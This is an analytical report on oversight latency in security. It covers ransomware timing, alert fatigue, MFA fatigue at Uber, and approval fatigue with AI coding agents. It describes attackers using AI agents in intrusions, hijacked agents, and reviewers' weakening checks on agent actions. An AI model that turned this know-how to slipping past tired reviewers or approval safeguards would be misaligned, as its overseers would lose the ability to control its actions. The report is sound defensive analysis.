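The point about privileges applies to AI agents. The agent in the 2 a.m. example copied every customer record in twelve minutes because the company had already given it access. Someone who hijacks such an agent gets the same advantage as a thief with an administrator's password, and may not need to break out to a second system.

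In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a China-linked group it designated GTG-1002. The group abused Anthropic's AI coding tool and hit 30 organisations, according to Cybersecurity Dive. That figure measures the campaign's scale rather than its speed, since a group could reach 30 organisations without moving especially fast inside any of them.

*AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026), an article for the cloud security company Sysdig, describes an intrusion on 10 May 2026. The attacker got into a server, took login details from it, and used them to reach and copy an internal database. Clark says the attack took less than an hour, but the article's timestamps run from 18:23:44 to 19:32:23, or about 69 minutes.

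After the first session on the server ended, 48 of the 69 minutes passed before the attacker used the stolen login details. The rest of the attack took just under six minutes, and its final phase, which included copying the database, lasted 113 seconds. Clark suggests that the attacker spent the pause moving the login details from one set of tools to another. The article also gives the length of the pause as four minutes, which doesn't fit the timestamps. If a person made the transfer by hand, automating it would have cut the attack to about 21 minutes.

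The pause was the defenders' best chance to intervene. By responding within an hour of the break-in, they could have cancelled the stolen login details before the attacker used them. After the first use, they had less than six minutes to respond.

Clark infers from the recorded commands that an AI agent was involved in the later stages, though nobody observed it directly. The commands included a note in Chinese that translates as "See what else we can do", which a prepared script would not need. The attacker also guessed at the contents of a database that nothing on the machine identified. A person could hardly have run eight parallel sessions in under two minutes while working out what to do next. The inference is reasonable, but it rests on one case, and Sysdig sells tools for detecting such attacks.

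Even with an agent carrying out much of it, this intrusion took about as long as the fastest quarter of Unit 42's cases in 2025. Clark doesn't claim that it showed new capabilities either, and argues that the main change is lower cost. Attackers used to need engineering time to prepare for each new target, but an agent can work out the steps as it goes.

### Worms were faster

Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, thinks much of the talk about AI and speed is marketing. In *Machine Speed is a lie*, written as MalwareTech (2026), he argues that attackers have automated their work for decades. His main examples are worms, programs that copy themselves between computers without anyone directing them.

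In 2003 the number of computers infected by the Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds, and the worm reached almost every vulnerable system in under ten minutes. At that rate, one infection grows to more than 100,000 in about two and a half minutes. WannaCry, by Hutchins's account, spread to between 3 and 16 million computers. It encrypted only a couple of hundred thousand of them because Hutchins had activated its kill switch, which stopped the encryption but not the spread.

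Hutchins adds that language models are among the slowest forms of automation. WannaCry could have infected hundreds of systems in the time ChatGPT takes to answer "hello". Most criminals also have little reason to build attacks with AI when they can buy a ready-made service that works better. Hutchins thinks news coverage is misleading because every attack that involves AI makes headlines. The press covered the "first AI-powered ransomware" for weeks, but it turned out to be a university research project that nobody had used in an attack.

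Hutchins is right about raw speed. The Slammer worm would have multiplied about ninefold in 27 seconds, the time taken by the fastest breakout CrowdStrike has recorded. A supervisor who needed several minutes to respond was already too slow in 2003, and faster staff would not have solved the problem.

Hutchins's claim, in an article published on 3 September 2026, that most attackers were not adopting generative AI, "at least not yet", has held up less well. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, with incidents in several sectors. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers using software frameworks, originally built to test an organisation's defences, that let AI agents carry out intrusions. This shows that adoption was under way within weeks of Hutchins's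 article, though not that most criminals now use AI.

The change came too late to be reflected in the NCSC's annual review. When the agency launched the review on 3 November, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. The companies' 2025 figures are older still, so they can't show how these frameworks have affected breakout times.

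The NCSC agrees with much of the rest of Hutchins's argument. It says the attacks exploit no new weaknesses, the tools give attackers no new capability, and good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. But it finds that the tools work faster than human attackers without them, search more exhaustively, learn instantly from failure and cost little to run. A forgotten password or unprotected connection that might have gone unnoticed for years can now turn up in minutes. The agency gives no breakout or exfiltration times, so its assessment supports the claim that attacks are getting faster but doesn't show by how much.

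Prevention also has limits. Kutscher estimates that the mean time to exploit a flaw has fallen to minus seven days, which means that attackers routinely use flaws before a patch exists. Patching can't stop those attacks, but an organisation can still limit what an intruder reaches afterwards.

For most intrusions, language models are better compared with human intruders than with worms, the comparison Hutchins makes. CrowdStrike found no malware in 82% of the attacks it detected in 2025, and CyberScoop links this to attackers who work by hand with legitimate tools and stolen accounts. These intruders have to look around, read what they find and choose the next step. A worm can copy itself thousands of times while a person reads one screen, but it can't decide which files are worth stealing.

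An AI agent can make that kind of choice quickly. Clark notes that a script that runs into something unexpected will give up or fall back on a fixed alternative, while an agent reads the result and tries something else. In the Sysdig case, there were eight sessions in 113 seconds, or about one every 14 seconds, and the attacker went from listing the database's tables to copying six of them in half a minute. That is very slow compared with Slammer, but defenders have long benefited from the time human intruders spend thinking, and an agent removes much of that time.

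If the NCSC and Clark are right that AI mainly makes competent attacks cheaper, the next annual reports should show more intrusions at speeds that were unusual in 2025, even if the fastest recorded times barely change. The NCSC says the new frameworks are noisy and easy to detect for now, though this may change if their makers put more effort into stealth. Noisy attacks are detected sooner, so whether defenders stop them in time depends mostly on how soon someone acts on the alert.

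## Do attackers strike when nobody is watching?

An alert at three on a Sunday morning may go unread for hours. Security companies have tracked the timing of ransomware attacks for years, and most attacks begin at night or at the weekend. But nights and weekends also make up most of the week, so a high share alone is weak evidence that attackers choose those hours deliberately.

### Nights and weekends

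*Nowhere, man* (2026), the latest of the security company Sophos' regular reports on attackers, covers 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025. Attackers launched 88% of the ransomware and carried out 79% of the data thefts outside business hours, which Sophos defines as 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., Monday to Friday, in the victim's local time.

Sophos counts 50 business hours a week rather than 40, so if attacks were timed at random, 70% would fall outside business hours instead of 76%. The actual share was 18 percentage points higher for ransomware and nine points higher for data theft. Per hour, attackers launched ransomware about three times as often outside business hours as during them, and stole data about 1.6 times as often.

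Sophos doesn't say how many ransomware launches it could time, but the smallest number that gives its figure of 88.10% outside business hours is 42, with 37 outside those hours. Even with only 42 launches, random timing would produce a share that high less than 1% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation. The evidence is weaker for data theft. The 78.85% figure could come from as few as 52 cases, and random timing would then produce a share that high more than 10% of the time.

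Attacks seem to cluster at night more than on weekends. Sophos found that ransomware launches were spread almost evenly across the days of the week, with a slight bump on Thursdays and Fridays. It also recorded the start times of 321 attacks of several kinds since January 2023. Of these, 37% began between 11 p.m. and 3 a.m., which is 17% of the day. The four hours with the fewest attacks all fell between 6 a.m. and noon.

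Older figures are closer to chance. In the cases the security company FireEye investigated from 2017 to 2019, attackers launched 76% of ransomware after hours, according to SecurityWeek. FireEye defined working hours as the same 50-hour week that Sophos used. *Most ransomware attacks take place outside the working hours* (Paganini, 2020) splits the 76% into 49% on weekday nights and 27% at weekends. Weekday nights make up 42% of the week and weekends 29%, so weekends had slightly fewer attacks than random timing would produce.

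Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues (2024) report in *Ransomware Rebounds* that about 75% of the ransomware attacks Mandiant investigated in 2023 happened outside business hours, slightly less than in the two years before. They thought that attackers had become "less deliberate in their timing". If Mandiant counts 50 business hours a week, 75% is five points higher than chance would predict, but if it counts 40, there is no excess. Sophos' figure may be much higher because 84% of its cases came from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees, which probably have less security cover at night.

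Semperis' *Ransomware Holiday Risk Report* (2025) suggests weekends matter more than this. The company, which sells protection for login systems, surveyed 1,500 IT and security professionals in ten countries in the first half of 2025. Of those whose organisations had been ransomware targets in the past year, 52% said the attack came on a weekend or holiday, whereas weekends and ten or so public holidays make up about 31% of the year.

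Sophos' logged times are better evidence than these answers, which rely on memory. People may remember an attack on a holiday better than one on an ordinary weekday. Repeated attacks could also inflate the figure. If an organisation is attacked twice at random times, there is a 53% chance that at least one attack falls on a weekend or holiday, and its security manager might well answer yes.

The survey is more useful on staffing, which respondents know first-hand. Among organisations with a security operations centre, 78% cut its staff by half or more on weekends and holidays, and 6% leave it unstaffed. When asked why, 62% said they wanted to give employees a better work-life balance, 47% said the business was closed, and 29% said they hadn't expected an attack.

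Halving the staff can more than double the delay. Prophet Security reports that an investigation takes 75 minutes. At that rate, four analysts can investigate about 25 alerts in an eight-hour shift, and two can investigate about 13. If 20 alerts arrive, the full team of four finishes them all, while a weekend team of two leaves about seven for the next shift. Fewer alerts may arrive when the business is closed, which would shorten the queue.

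### Kaseya and the holiday warning

On 31 August 2021, the week before Labor Day, the FBI and the US cyber agency CISA jointly warned about ransomware attacks on holidays and weekends. CISA's *Ransomware Awareness for Holidays and Weekends* (2021) says that attacking at these times can give attackers a "head start", because the victim's defenders and IT support are at limited capacity for an extended time. The agencies knew of no specific threat to the coming weekend, but they pointed to three recent attacks, which Vumetric's *FBI, CISA* (2021) identifies as those on Colonial Pipeline, the meat producer JBS and the software company Kaseya.

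Kaseya makes a tool that IT providers use to manage their customers' computers remotely. Over the Fourth of July weekend in 2021, the REvil ransomware gang hit dozens of Kaseya's customers and up to 1,500 businesses further downstream. The Fourth fell on a Sunday that year, so many offices stayed closed on Monday too. Schwartau's worst case for reaching someone is 64 hours over an ordinary weekend, which becomes 88 hours over a long one. Many of the victims also depended on an IT provider that was itself under attack, so a shop owner who noticed the problem on Saturday may have had nobody free to call.

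Attackers hit JBS over another long weekend, Memorial Day, and the company paid an $11 million ransom. Colonial Pipeline is a weaker example because the attack came just before Mother's Day, which is always a Sunday in the United States and so adds no day off.

Three attacks picked for their dates can't show that attackers prefer holidays. The FBI's complaint centre received 2,084 ransomware complaints in the first seven months of 2021, but the warning doesn't give the number of attacks that fell on holiday weekends. Later data from Sophos and Mandiant support the agencies' broader claim that attackers tend to strike when offices are closed, but neither company counts public holidays separately. The agencies' main advice was to monitor continuously over holidays and name on-call staff. That makes sense even if attackers don't choose holidays deliberately, because an attack that happens to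 begin on one still needs a response.

### Four days at Bangladesh Bank

Weekends that fell on different days in the countries involved, along with a public holiday, delayed the response to the theft from Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank. In May 2015, someone opened accounts under false names at a branch of RCBC, a bank in Manila, and left them dormant. Around midnight on Thursday 4 February 2016, thieves began sending payment orders in Bangladesh Bank's name to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which held some of its dollars. They sent 35 orders worth $951 million, according to a timeline by the Philippine investigative outlet PCIJ (2020), and $81 million reached four of the accounts.

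| Day | Dhaka | New York | Manila | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 5 February | Weekend | Open | Open | The $81 million arrives, and $22.7 million leaves one account in the afternoon |
| Saturday 6 February | Weekend | Weekend | Weekend | Bangladesh Bank discovers the fraud and can't reach New York by phone |
| Sunday 7 February | Open | Weekend | Weekend | Bangladesh Bank is still trying to cancel the payments |
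| Monday 8 February | Open | Open | Chinese New Year | Bangladesh Bank asks RCBC late in the day to freeze the money |
| Tuesday 9 February | Open | Open | Open | Nearly $58 million leaves the accounts in the morning |

From Friday to Monday, there was no day on which both Dhaka and Manila were open.

The New York Fed noticed something wrong almost at once. It sent Bangladesh Bank two messages dated Thursday 4 February about "doubtful" payment instructions, according to the magazine Financial Advisor. But Bangladesh Bank had few staff in over the weekend and a printer error added to the delay, so it didn't discover the fraud until Saturday. Its officials then rang a number from the New York Fed's website, got no answer, and sent four emails and a fax. Of the five stages of oversight latency, detection ended on Thursday, but acknowledgement took until Saturday.

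Most of the money could still be recovered at that point. The Daily Star's *How millions from the Bangladesh Bank heist disappeared* recounts that all but Friday's $22.7 million stayed at RCBC over the long weekend. Bangladesh Bank sent its freeze request late on Monday, but an earlier request would probably also have waited until RCBC opened on Tuesday.

Documents described by Fortune (2016) show that RCBC's settlements department received the warnings as early as 9:15 a.m. on Tuesday, the same morning that about 70% of the stolen money left the accounts. A lawyer for the branch manager, whom RCBC had fired, said the bank failed to act urgently on the warnings. The lawyer had an obvious interest in blaming the bank, but RCBC was open that morning and had the warnings, so the holidays don't explain why the money got out then.

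### Did the attackers choose the hour?

Sophos, Semperis and CISA infer attackers' motive from the timing of the attacks. None of them quotes a message in which an attacker explains the choice of hour, which would be the best evidence of intent. FireEye was more cautious than most, and wrote that some attackers "possibly intentionally" strike after hours because they expect a slower response.

Attackers usually have time to choose when to strike. Sadayappan and colleagues report that in the ransomware cases Mandiant investigated in 2023, the median time between first access and launching the ransomware was six days. An intruder who has been inside that long can easily wait another twelve hours for the office to empty.

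The Bangladesh Bank theft has the strongest signs of planning. Dhaka Tribune (2016) and Byron's *Hackers chose weekend to break into BB systems* both report that the thieves timed the orders for the weekend. They infer this from the dates, but reasonably so. The accounts had been ready for nine months, the orders went out as the Bangladeshi weekend began, and that weekend was one of the few followed by a Monday holiday in Manila. Security experts also thought the thieves had spied on bank staff, which would have shown them when people were at work.

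Another possible explanation for the timing of ransomware attacks is that the attackers work office hours in another time zone. *Ransomware Operators Keep Business Hours. The Data Proves It* (Paganini, 2026) describes an analysis of 16,699 posts in which 200 gangs named their victims over two years. Monday had 3,080 posts and Sunday had 1,189, and half of all posts appeared between 15:00 and 23:00 UTC. The analysts inferred that the gangs keep office hours in Eastern Europe, the Balkans or Russia.

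The posts are good evidence that the gangs keep a working week, but the hours don't match office hours in Russia, because 15:00 to 23:00 UTC is 6 p.m. to 2 a.m. in Moscow. The time of a post is also when a gang published a victim's name, which can be weeks after the attack.

Sophos' data allow a better test. In summer, a nine-to-six shift in Moscow runs from 2 a.m. to 11 a.m. in New York and from 7 a.m. to 4 p.m. in London. Gangs on that shift would hit many victims in the morning, but Sophos recorded the fewest attacks then. The same shift in Beijing fits much better for American victims, since it runs from 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. in New York. Sophos could help settle whether attackers work a fixed shift or wait for night by publishing the hours separately for each region. Attackers on a fixed shift would strike American and European victims at different local times, while those who wait for night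 would strike both at night.

Defenders may also stop more attacks during the day, which would make night attacks look more common than they are. Sophos' figure counts only ransomware that attackers managed to launch. If attempts were spread evenly over the week and defenders stopped two-thirds of them during business hours but none at other times, 88% of launches would still fall outside business hours. The real difference in how often defenders stop attacks is probably smaller, so it explains only part of the excess of launches outside business hours.

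Ransomware gangs probably prefer to attack at night, but the evidence that they prefer weekends is weak. If gangs work less at weekends, as their posts suggest, an even spread of launches across the week could hide some preference for weekend attacks.

### When the agent works all night

A human employee's account is normally inactive at night, so activity at 3 a.m. is suspicious in itself. CISA lists attempted activity at unusual login times among the signs defenders should look for. An agent that runs all night is normally active at 3 a.m., so its supervisors can't treat the hour as a warning sign.

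The time of an attack is also weaker evidence of intent when an agent is involved. A hijacked agent may come across the attacker's instructions at any time, so the harm can begin at night without anyone having chosen that time. The same is true of agents that misbehave without an attacker. For example, OpenAI agents were active over a weekend during the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but nobody has shown that they chose the date.

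Suppose an agent runs around the clock, its supervisors work nine to five on weekdays, and nobody is on call. If the agent goes wrong at a random moment, there is a 38% chance that this happens during the 64-hour weekend gap, and the harm then continues for 32 hours on average before anyone arrives. There is also a 38% chance that it happens on one of the four weeknights, when the average wait is eight hours. Over the whole week, the average wait is about 15 hours.

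Faster work during office hours would barely change that average. A brief check at noon on Saturday and Sunday would cut it to about seven hours. It would also cut the longest gap, which a deliberate attacker would look for, from 64 hours to 24. An on-call engineer who responded in 28 minutes, like the one in the 2 a.m. example, would cut the delay much further, if the monitoring software raised an alert and the alert woke her.

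An agent that needs approval for risky actions may have to wait from Friday evening until Monday morning. Managers may therefore be tempted to waive approvals outside office hours, when a mistake would go unnoticed for longest. They could instead withhold the agent's riskier permissions until someone is back at work.

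## What happens when reviewers get too many alerts and approval requests?

A security desk staffed all weekend can still miss an attack if the person on duty has stopped reading the alerts. Alert fatigue is the decline in attention that follows many alerts, most of them false or unimportant. Approval fatigue is the same decline caused by repeated permission requests from an AI agent.

In the best-known case, attackers stole customers' credit card data from the American retailer Target in 2013. Target had installed a $1.6 million malware detector months earlier. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) recounts that the detector raised an alarm, which the security team in Bangalore escalated to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The detector could have deleted the malicious file by itself, but Target's security staff had switched that function off.

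### More alerts than anyone can read

Security operations centres rarely let outsiders see their records, but the one at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois did. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, analyses 115 million alerts that the centre's network monitor raised between 2018 and 2022. In the last 19 months of that period, the monitor raised about 25,000 alerts a day. A router dealt with 45% of them automatically, which left about 13,800 a day for a team of nine. If all nine spent eight hours every day on alerts alone, each alert would get about 19 seconds of one person's time.

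Only 1,114 of the 14.4 million alerts from those 19 months, about one in 13,000, belonged to successful attacks. Even someone who read every alert would have missed four of the 11 successful attacks that the researchers could compare with the alerts, because those four left no trace there.

Surveys report lower daily counts, but their figures vary widely. Prophet Security found a median of about 100 alerts a day but a mean close to 1,000, because a few very large organisations raise the mean. A Ponemon Institute survey, covered by CIO Dive, found a mean of 4,330. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) calculates that a centre receiving 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 analysts, working without breaks, to give each alert ten minutes. Only 22% of centres in Prophet Security's survey had more than 100 analysts.

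In all three surveys, more than a quarter of alerts are never investigated. The average is 28% in Prophet Security's survey, 42% in Microsoft's *Unify now or pay later* (2026), and 63% in the Ponemon survey, which the AI company Crogl paid for. All three companies sell AI tools for this work and gain from making the problem look large.

### What counts as a false alarm

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven security operations centres. Of the 20 surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. The 99% in the study's title comes from one lead analyst, who said that 99% of the team's alarms were false and that analysts still had to look at all of them.

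The researchers asked what analysts meant by "false" and found that most of these alarms were accurate. Analysts called them benign triggers, meaning that the tool detects what it was designed to detect, but the organisation has a legitimate reason for the activity. For example, a company may knowingly keep an outdated version of Java, and its tools report every copy. Other alarms came from crude rules. One analyst had a customer that set off a database-attack alarm whenever it sold a certain table, because the product's name contained words that also occur in such attacks. The rule was poor, but the team felt it couldn't switch it off.

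Yang and colleagues later found that at least 49% of the Illinois alerts were benign triggers and another 27% were real attacks that failed. They couldn't establish a cause for most of the rest. One address that appeared to have attacked the centre on 573 separate days belonged to a test scanner that a member of the security team had set up without documenting it.

A more accurate detector would do little about benign triggers, because the detector has already correctly identified the activity. Analysts need to know what the rest of the organisation is doing, and often nobody tells them. One interviewee's team investigated a surge in unfamiliar traffic and found that colleagues had installed a new security tool. An AI agent is likely to add to this problem. If it copies customer records every night for a backup, it will set off the same alert as a thief would, and after a few weeks the engineer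 on call will assume the alert means a backup.

| Source | Basis | Alerts a day | False or harmless | Not investigated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | One centre's logs, 2020–2022 | About 25,000 | At least 49%, plus 27% failed attacks | Not given |
| Microsoft | 300 respondents, 2025 | Not given | 46% (estimate) | 42% |
| Prophet Security | 250 respondents, 2026 | Median about 100, mean near 1,000 | Not given | 28% |
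| CIO Dive | 649 respondents, 2026 | Mean 4,330 | Not given | 63% |

The security company Arctic Wolf, which had a larger sample than any of the surveys, found that 71% of alerts from more than 10,000 customer environments were false alarms. SC Media, which reported the figure, says many of them came from routine actions such as logins from unusual places. Some of the gap between 46% and 71% may exist because people differ on whether an alert with a benign trigger counts as false.

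### What analysts do with the surplus

Many analysts leave alerts unread, including some that matter. In Prophet Security's survey, 60% of respondents said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later proved serious, meaning that it put customer data at risk or disrupted the business. For 34%, this happened at least three times in a year.

Some teams turn off detection rules because they lack the people to investigate the alerts. Forty percent of the same respondents had done this or said they might. Disabling rules makes the published figures look better than they should, because alerts from a disabled rule never count as uninvestigated.

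Other reviewers pass the alerts on. Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed analysts at companies that monitor other firms' networks. The analysts feared looking incompetent or incurring fines if they missed something. One engineer said that they therefore raised quite a lot of alarms with customers to be on the safe side, which leaves the customers, who know less about security, to sort them.

The analysts who do read the alerts are fairly good at judging them. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) tested 12 employees of a working security operations centre on real alarms from their own systems. The employees judged 83% of the alarms correctly but could rarely give a correct reason. The percentage is rough because only 12 people took part, and they knew that researchers were watching.

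Even an analyst with 83% accuracy can pass on mostly false alarms when real attacks are rare. If 10 out of 1,000 alerts are real and the analyst judges 83% of each kind correctly, the analyst passes on about eight real attacks and 168 harmless events, so 95% of what the next reviewer receives is harmless. That reviewer then has good reason to stop reading carefully. Similarly, a Citigroup trader in 2022 overrode a long list of pop-up warnings before making a mistaken share sale.

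### Login prompts and the Uber breach

Approval requests became a security problem before AI agents were common. Many companies protect accounts with a second check after the password, and for years this was usually a message on the employee's phone with a button to approve the login.

In September 2022 an intruder got into Uber's internal systems through a contractor's account. According to Uber, the intruder had the contractor's password, probably bought from criminals, and repeatedly tried to log in. Each attempt sent the contractor an approval request, which kept the intruder out until the contractor eventually accepted one. The intruder then reached several employees' accounts, posted a message to a company-wide chat channel and downloaded some internal messages and invoice information.

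The second check had worked until then, but a single tap was enough to defeat it. Such requests show a person two buttons and almost no information, and people usually approve them because nearly all follow their own logins.

Number matching requires the user to type a number, usually of two digits, from the login screen into the phone app. Someone who didn't start the login can't see the number, so they can't let a stranger in with an absent-minded tap. Microsoft made this standard in its Authenticator app in May 2023. It adds a few seconds to each legitimate login. CISA recommends it as a stopgap for organisations that can't yet adopt login methods that resist phishing.

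Number matching works because it no longer relies on the user's attention. If the user is distracted, the account stays closed. This is harder to do with AI agents because the person who receives an agent's request usually started the agent, and any code they had to type would be on the same screen. Typing it would show that they were present but not that they had understood the request. Before deleting a database, an agent could instead ask its user to type the database's name, which would at least make the user read it. But after many deletions, people would probably copy the name as automatically as they used to press the button.

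### How users answer an agent's requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, used to ask for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, reports that the figure had reached 97%.

A high approval rate is weak evidence of inattention, because if 97% of the commands are harmless, a perfectly careful user will also approve 97%. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, which is a better clue. They evidently do push back when they have a whole plan to judge, although many of those rejections probably mean that the user wanted something different, not that the plan was dangerous.

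Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research company, who knew it only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. A classifier, software that Anthropic built to judge each command, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

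The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is the clearest published sign of approval fatigue with an AI agent. But fatigue within a session caused few of the misses. If the testers had kept up their early refusal rate, they would have refused about 179 commands instead of 143, which would have prevented about 36 of the 910 misses.

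The testers may have already formed a habit of clicking "approve" over months in earlier jobs, which a short break wouldn't undo. They may also have cared less than real users would, since they were working in a test environment with none of their own files at risk. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to replace manual approval with the classifier for most customers. The 13.6% therefore probably understates what a programmer would catch in an important project of their own, but the true rate would have to be several times higher for manual approval to look like a strong safeguard.

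Many users have stopped answering requests. As of June 2026, 49.5% of those who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that approves certain commands in advance. Most of them had a rule so broad that it allowed practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission requests.

People let Claude Code work without approvals more often as they gain experience. New users do so in about 20% of sessions, and users with roughly 750 sessions do so in more than 40%, according to Anthropic data reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which people stop approving each step and instead intervene when something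 looks wrong.

Some of the change may have other causes. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's own account of the data, points out that the product requires manual approval by default, so users may just be changing the setting to suit themselves once they know the product well. People who dislike giving an agent freedom are also less likely to reach their 750th session.

Users who rely on interrupting an agent have to stop it before it does something that can't be undone. Anthropic's figures measure how often users interrupt, but not whether they do so in time.

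### Does the work itself wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing an agent gradually erodes the skills that oversight requires. They build on the work of psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described the "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails. Someone who stops writing code because an agent does it will eventually struggle to spot errors in the agent's code.

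They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI models on human feedback, and may count an approval as a sign that the agent did well. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour agents that write confident, easily skimmed summaries, even if no developer intends this. Later users will then find it even harder to notice problems.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often partway through a long plan. The difference is real, but theirs is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation and from users' own reports. Anthropic's experiment supports the claim that attention drops within a session, but it didn't test whether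 people lose skill over months.

### A model of a tiring reviewer

If people pay less attention with every request, asking more often could let more harm through. Turan (2026) worked out how this could happen in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, assuming the fatigue and using a language model to simulate the three reviewers who judged the actions' risk. Turan ran no human study, so the results show what follows from the assumptions, not how real people behave.

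Turan hand-labelled 125 actions that a coding agent might take, deliberately including many hard cases. Of these, 42 were safe, 52 needed a person's approval and 31 should never run. The last two groups make up the 83 dangerous actions.

The three simulated reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about rules, labelled the same actions. Turan measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 if reviewers always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance. They scored 0.52, which is usually considered moderate. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how much risk to accept. The majority label matched Turan's own 74% of the time. Another author could have counted noticeably more or fewer dangerous actions, and every percentage below depends on that count.

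Software then gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a chosen threshold run automatically, and the rest go to a human reviewer. Lowering the threshold means the reviewer has more actions to check.

In the model, the reviewer catches every dangerous action at first. After a number of reviews C, the reviewer's capacity, reliability falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%:

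r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here r is the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action and ℓ is the number of reviews so far. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, 80% at the 35th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

A dangerous action can get through because the software scores it too low to escalate or because the reviewer is too tired to catch it. Lowering the threshold for escalation reduces the first kind of miss but increases the second, because the reviewer has more actions to check. Turan tried different thresholds to find what share of actions should be escalated to let the least danger through.

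| Reviewer's capacity C | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions that pass at the best share | Dangerous actions that pass if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a reviewer capacity of 25, escalating all 125 actions lets through 57% of the dangerous ones, or about 47 of 83. Escalating only 80 actions (64%) lets through 42%, or about 35. The reviewer catches about twelve more dangerous actions because reviewing fewer actions saves attention.

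Even the best threshold works poorly, because the software scores hard cases badly. At that threshold, the reviewer handles more than three times as many actions as they can judge reliably. To be sure of stopping every dangerous action, the software had to escalate nearly all the safe ones too.

The model also leaves out the option of letting the reviewer rest. If a break restored full reliability, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 could judge the 125 actions in five sessions and miss nothing. Five rested reviewers could do the same working in parallel. This would take more time or money, but in the model it works far better than any threshold.

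Turan acknowledges that the reviewer is unrealistically accurate at the start, since real people make mistakes even when fresh. Anthropic's experiment suggests how much this matters. Suppose the reviewer catches 17% of dangerous actions in the first 50 reviews and 5% afterwards. About 90% of the dangerous actions get through if all 125 actions go to the reviewer, and about 90% would still get through if the software picked out 50 dangerous actions without error and let everything else run. Reducing the number of requests helps only if people read the remaining ones properly.

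The size of the effect also depends on the assumed fatigue curve. If reviewers' reliability levelled off at 70% instead of 20%, escalating everything would do much less harm. Turan proposes a study to measure the curve in real reviewers, which would show whether the effect is large enough to matter in practice. Attackers make the problem worse when they flood reviewers with requests.

### Fewer and better requests

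The most direct remedy is to ask less often. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that developers specify what an agent may do alone and save people's attention for decisions that need judgement. The drawback is that nobody reviews what the agent does alone. At Turan's best threshold, 45 of the 125 actions run without review. A security team that switches off a noisy detection rule makes the same trade-off, often without knowing what the rule would have caught.

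Asking for approval less often is safest for actions that a user can easily reverse, such as editing a file when an earlier version exists. An agent's request to send customer records outside the company is worth the interruption even if reviewers nearly always approve it.

Better approval requests make the reviewer think. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking people to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or to name the assumption their approval depends on. Each question takes time, and early evidence suggests that users dislike systems that make them rely less on the machine. Reviewers who are asked such questions fifty times a day will probably repeat the same answer, so the questions are useful mainly for rare, serious decisions.

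### Grouping

Grouping related alerts and approval requests also reduces the load. In a SANS Institute (2026) survey of 444 security professionals, practitioners complained of too many unconnected alerts and too little context. Grouping them well supplies some of that context.

The Illinois centre's monitor combined many scanning alerts from the same source into one. When Yang and colleagues undid the grouping, 14.4 million alerts became 49.5 million, so grouping had cut the number of alerts analysts received by about 70%. But the combined alerts no longer listed every machine the attacker had scanned, and only 52% of all alerts still identified a target. The researchers could recover many of the missing targets from connection logs, but the centre deletes those logs after two years.

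An agent can finish a logical unit of work and then show the user all the changes at once. This lets the user see how the changes fit together, which is hard to do from twenty separate requests. But the user reviews the actions only after the agent has taken them, so this method suits document edits and is useless for payments.

Approving a plan beforehand avoids that problem, and the 39% rejection rate suggests that people take plans seriously. But an agent may still depart from the plan, and according to research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced developers tend to treat the plan as a faithful guide to what the agent will do. So a company that relies on plans also needs software that stops the agent when it departs from one.

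### Rules for routine cases

Rules can settle routine cases without human review. The router in Illinois handled 6.5 million alerts this way, most of them either harmless scans or failed attacks that matched well-known patterns. Rules work the same way however many alerts arrive, but somebody has to decide in advance what is routine, and people who are tired of requests tend to write rules that are too broad. 43% of Claude Code's command-line users had approved a whole programming language in advance, which lets the agent run almost any program it writes in that language.

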